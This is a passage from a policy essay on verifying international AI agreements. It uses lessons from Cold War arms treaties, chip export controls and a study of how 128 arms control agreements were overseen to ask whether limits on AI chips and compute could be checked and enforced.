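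The technical argument is strong against limits on what people do with a model, but much weaker against limits on chips. Dodge and Hochberg themselves want the United States to restrict China's access to chips, including those it rents through the cloud. The United States could not enforce such restrictions without knowing where chips go and who uses them, and the same knowledge would help it verify a treaty. Dodge and Hochberg answer part of this objection in advance by admitting that some chips get past current controls. For example, three men in Singapore face charges of misleading suppliers about where servers with restricted Nvidia chips would end up.

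Moscow cheated on the four treaties mostly where inspectors had no routine access or could not have recognised the violation. It moved equipment beyond the Urals before it signed the CFE Treaty, misreported its forces on the flanks and secretly developed a missile banned by the INF Treaty. But it also destroyed its existing INF missiles and met its START limits, with American inspectors checking. An AI agreement would therefore be weakest at detecting hidden clusters and verifying what declared chips were computing.

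Detecting a violation may not be enough to end it. The United States suspected the 9M729 missile for more than a decade and never got Russia to give it up. Dodge and Hochberg point out that other governments also knew about Germany's violations in the 1920s and 1930s and did not act. Both cases were failures to enforce a limit rather than to verify it. With AI, a government would have much less time to decide what to do.

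Many arms control agreements have no verification. In *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI*, Wan, Tefera and colleagues used a database at Uppsala University to sort 128 agreements from 1817 to 2021 into four groups by type of oversight. The largest group, nearly 40 per cent, had none. In the second group parties could only raise concerns, in the third they reported on themselves, and in the fourth they accepted independent checks. The count gives a minor agreement the same weight as START, so it does not show what share of the world's weapons went unchecked.

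In the same data, verified agreements seem to depend heavily on timing. States concluded 17 in the 1990s, none in the 2000s and two in the 2010s, one of them New START. Wan and colleagues think such agreements require rivals to have some trust in each other while both feel vulnerable, and that this combination has disappeared since the Cold War ended. The dialogue and incident channel that the US and China agreed to in September 2026 would belong to the group in which parties can raise concerns, because neither government has to report its chips or let anyone count them.
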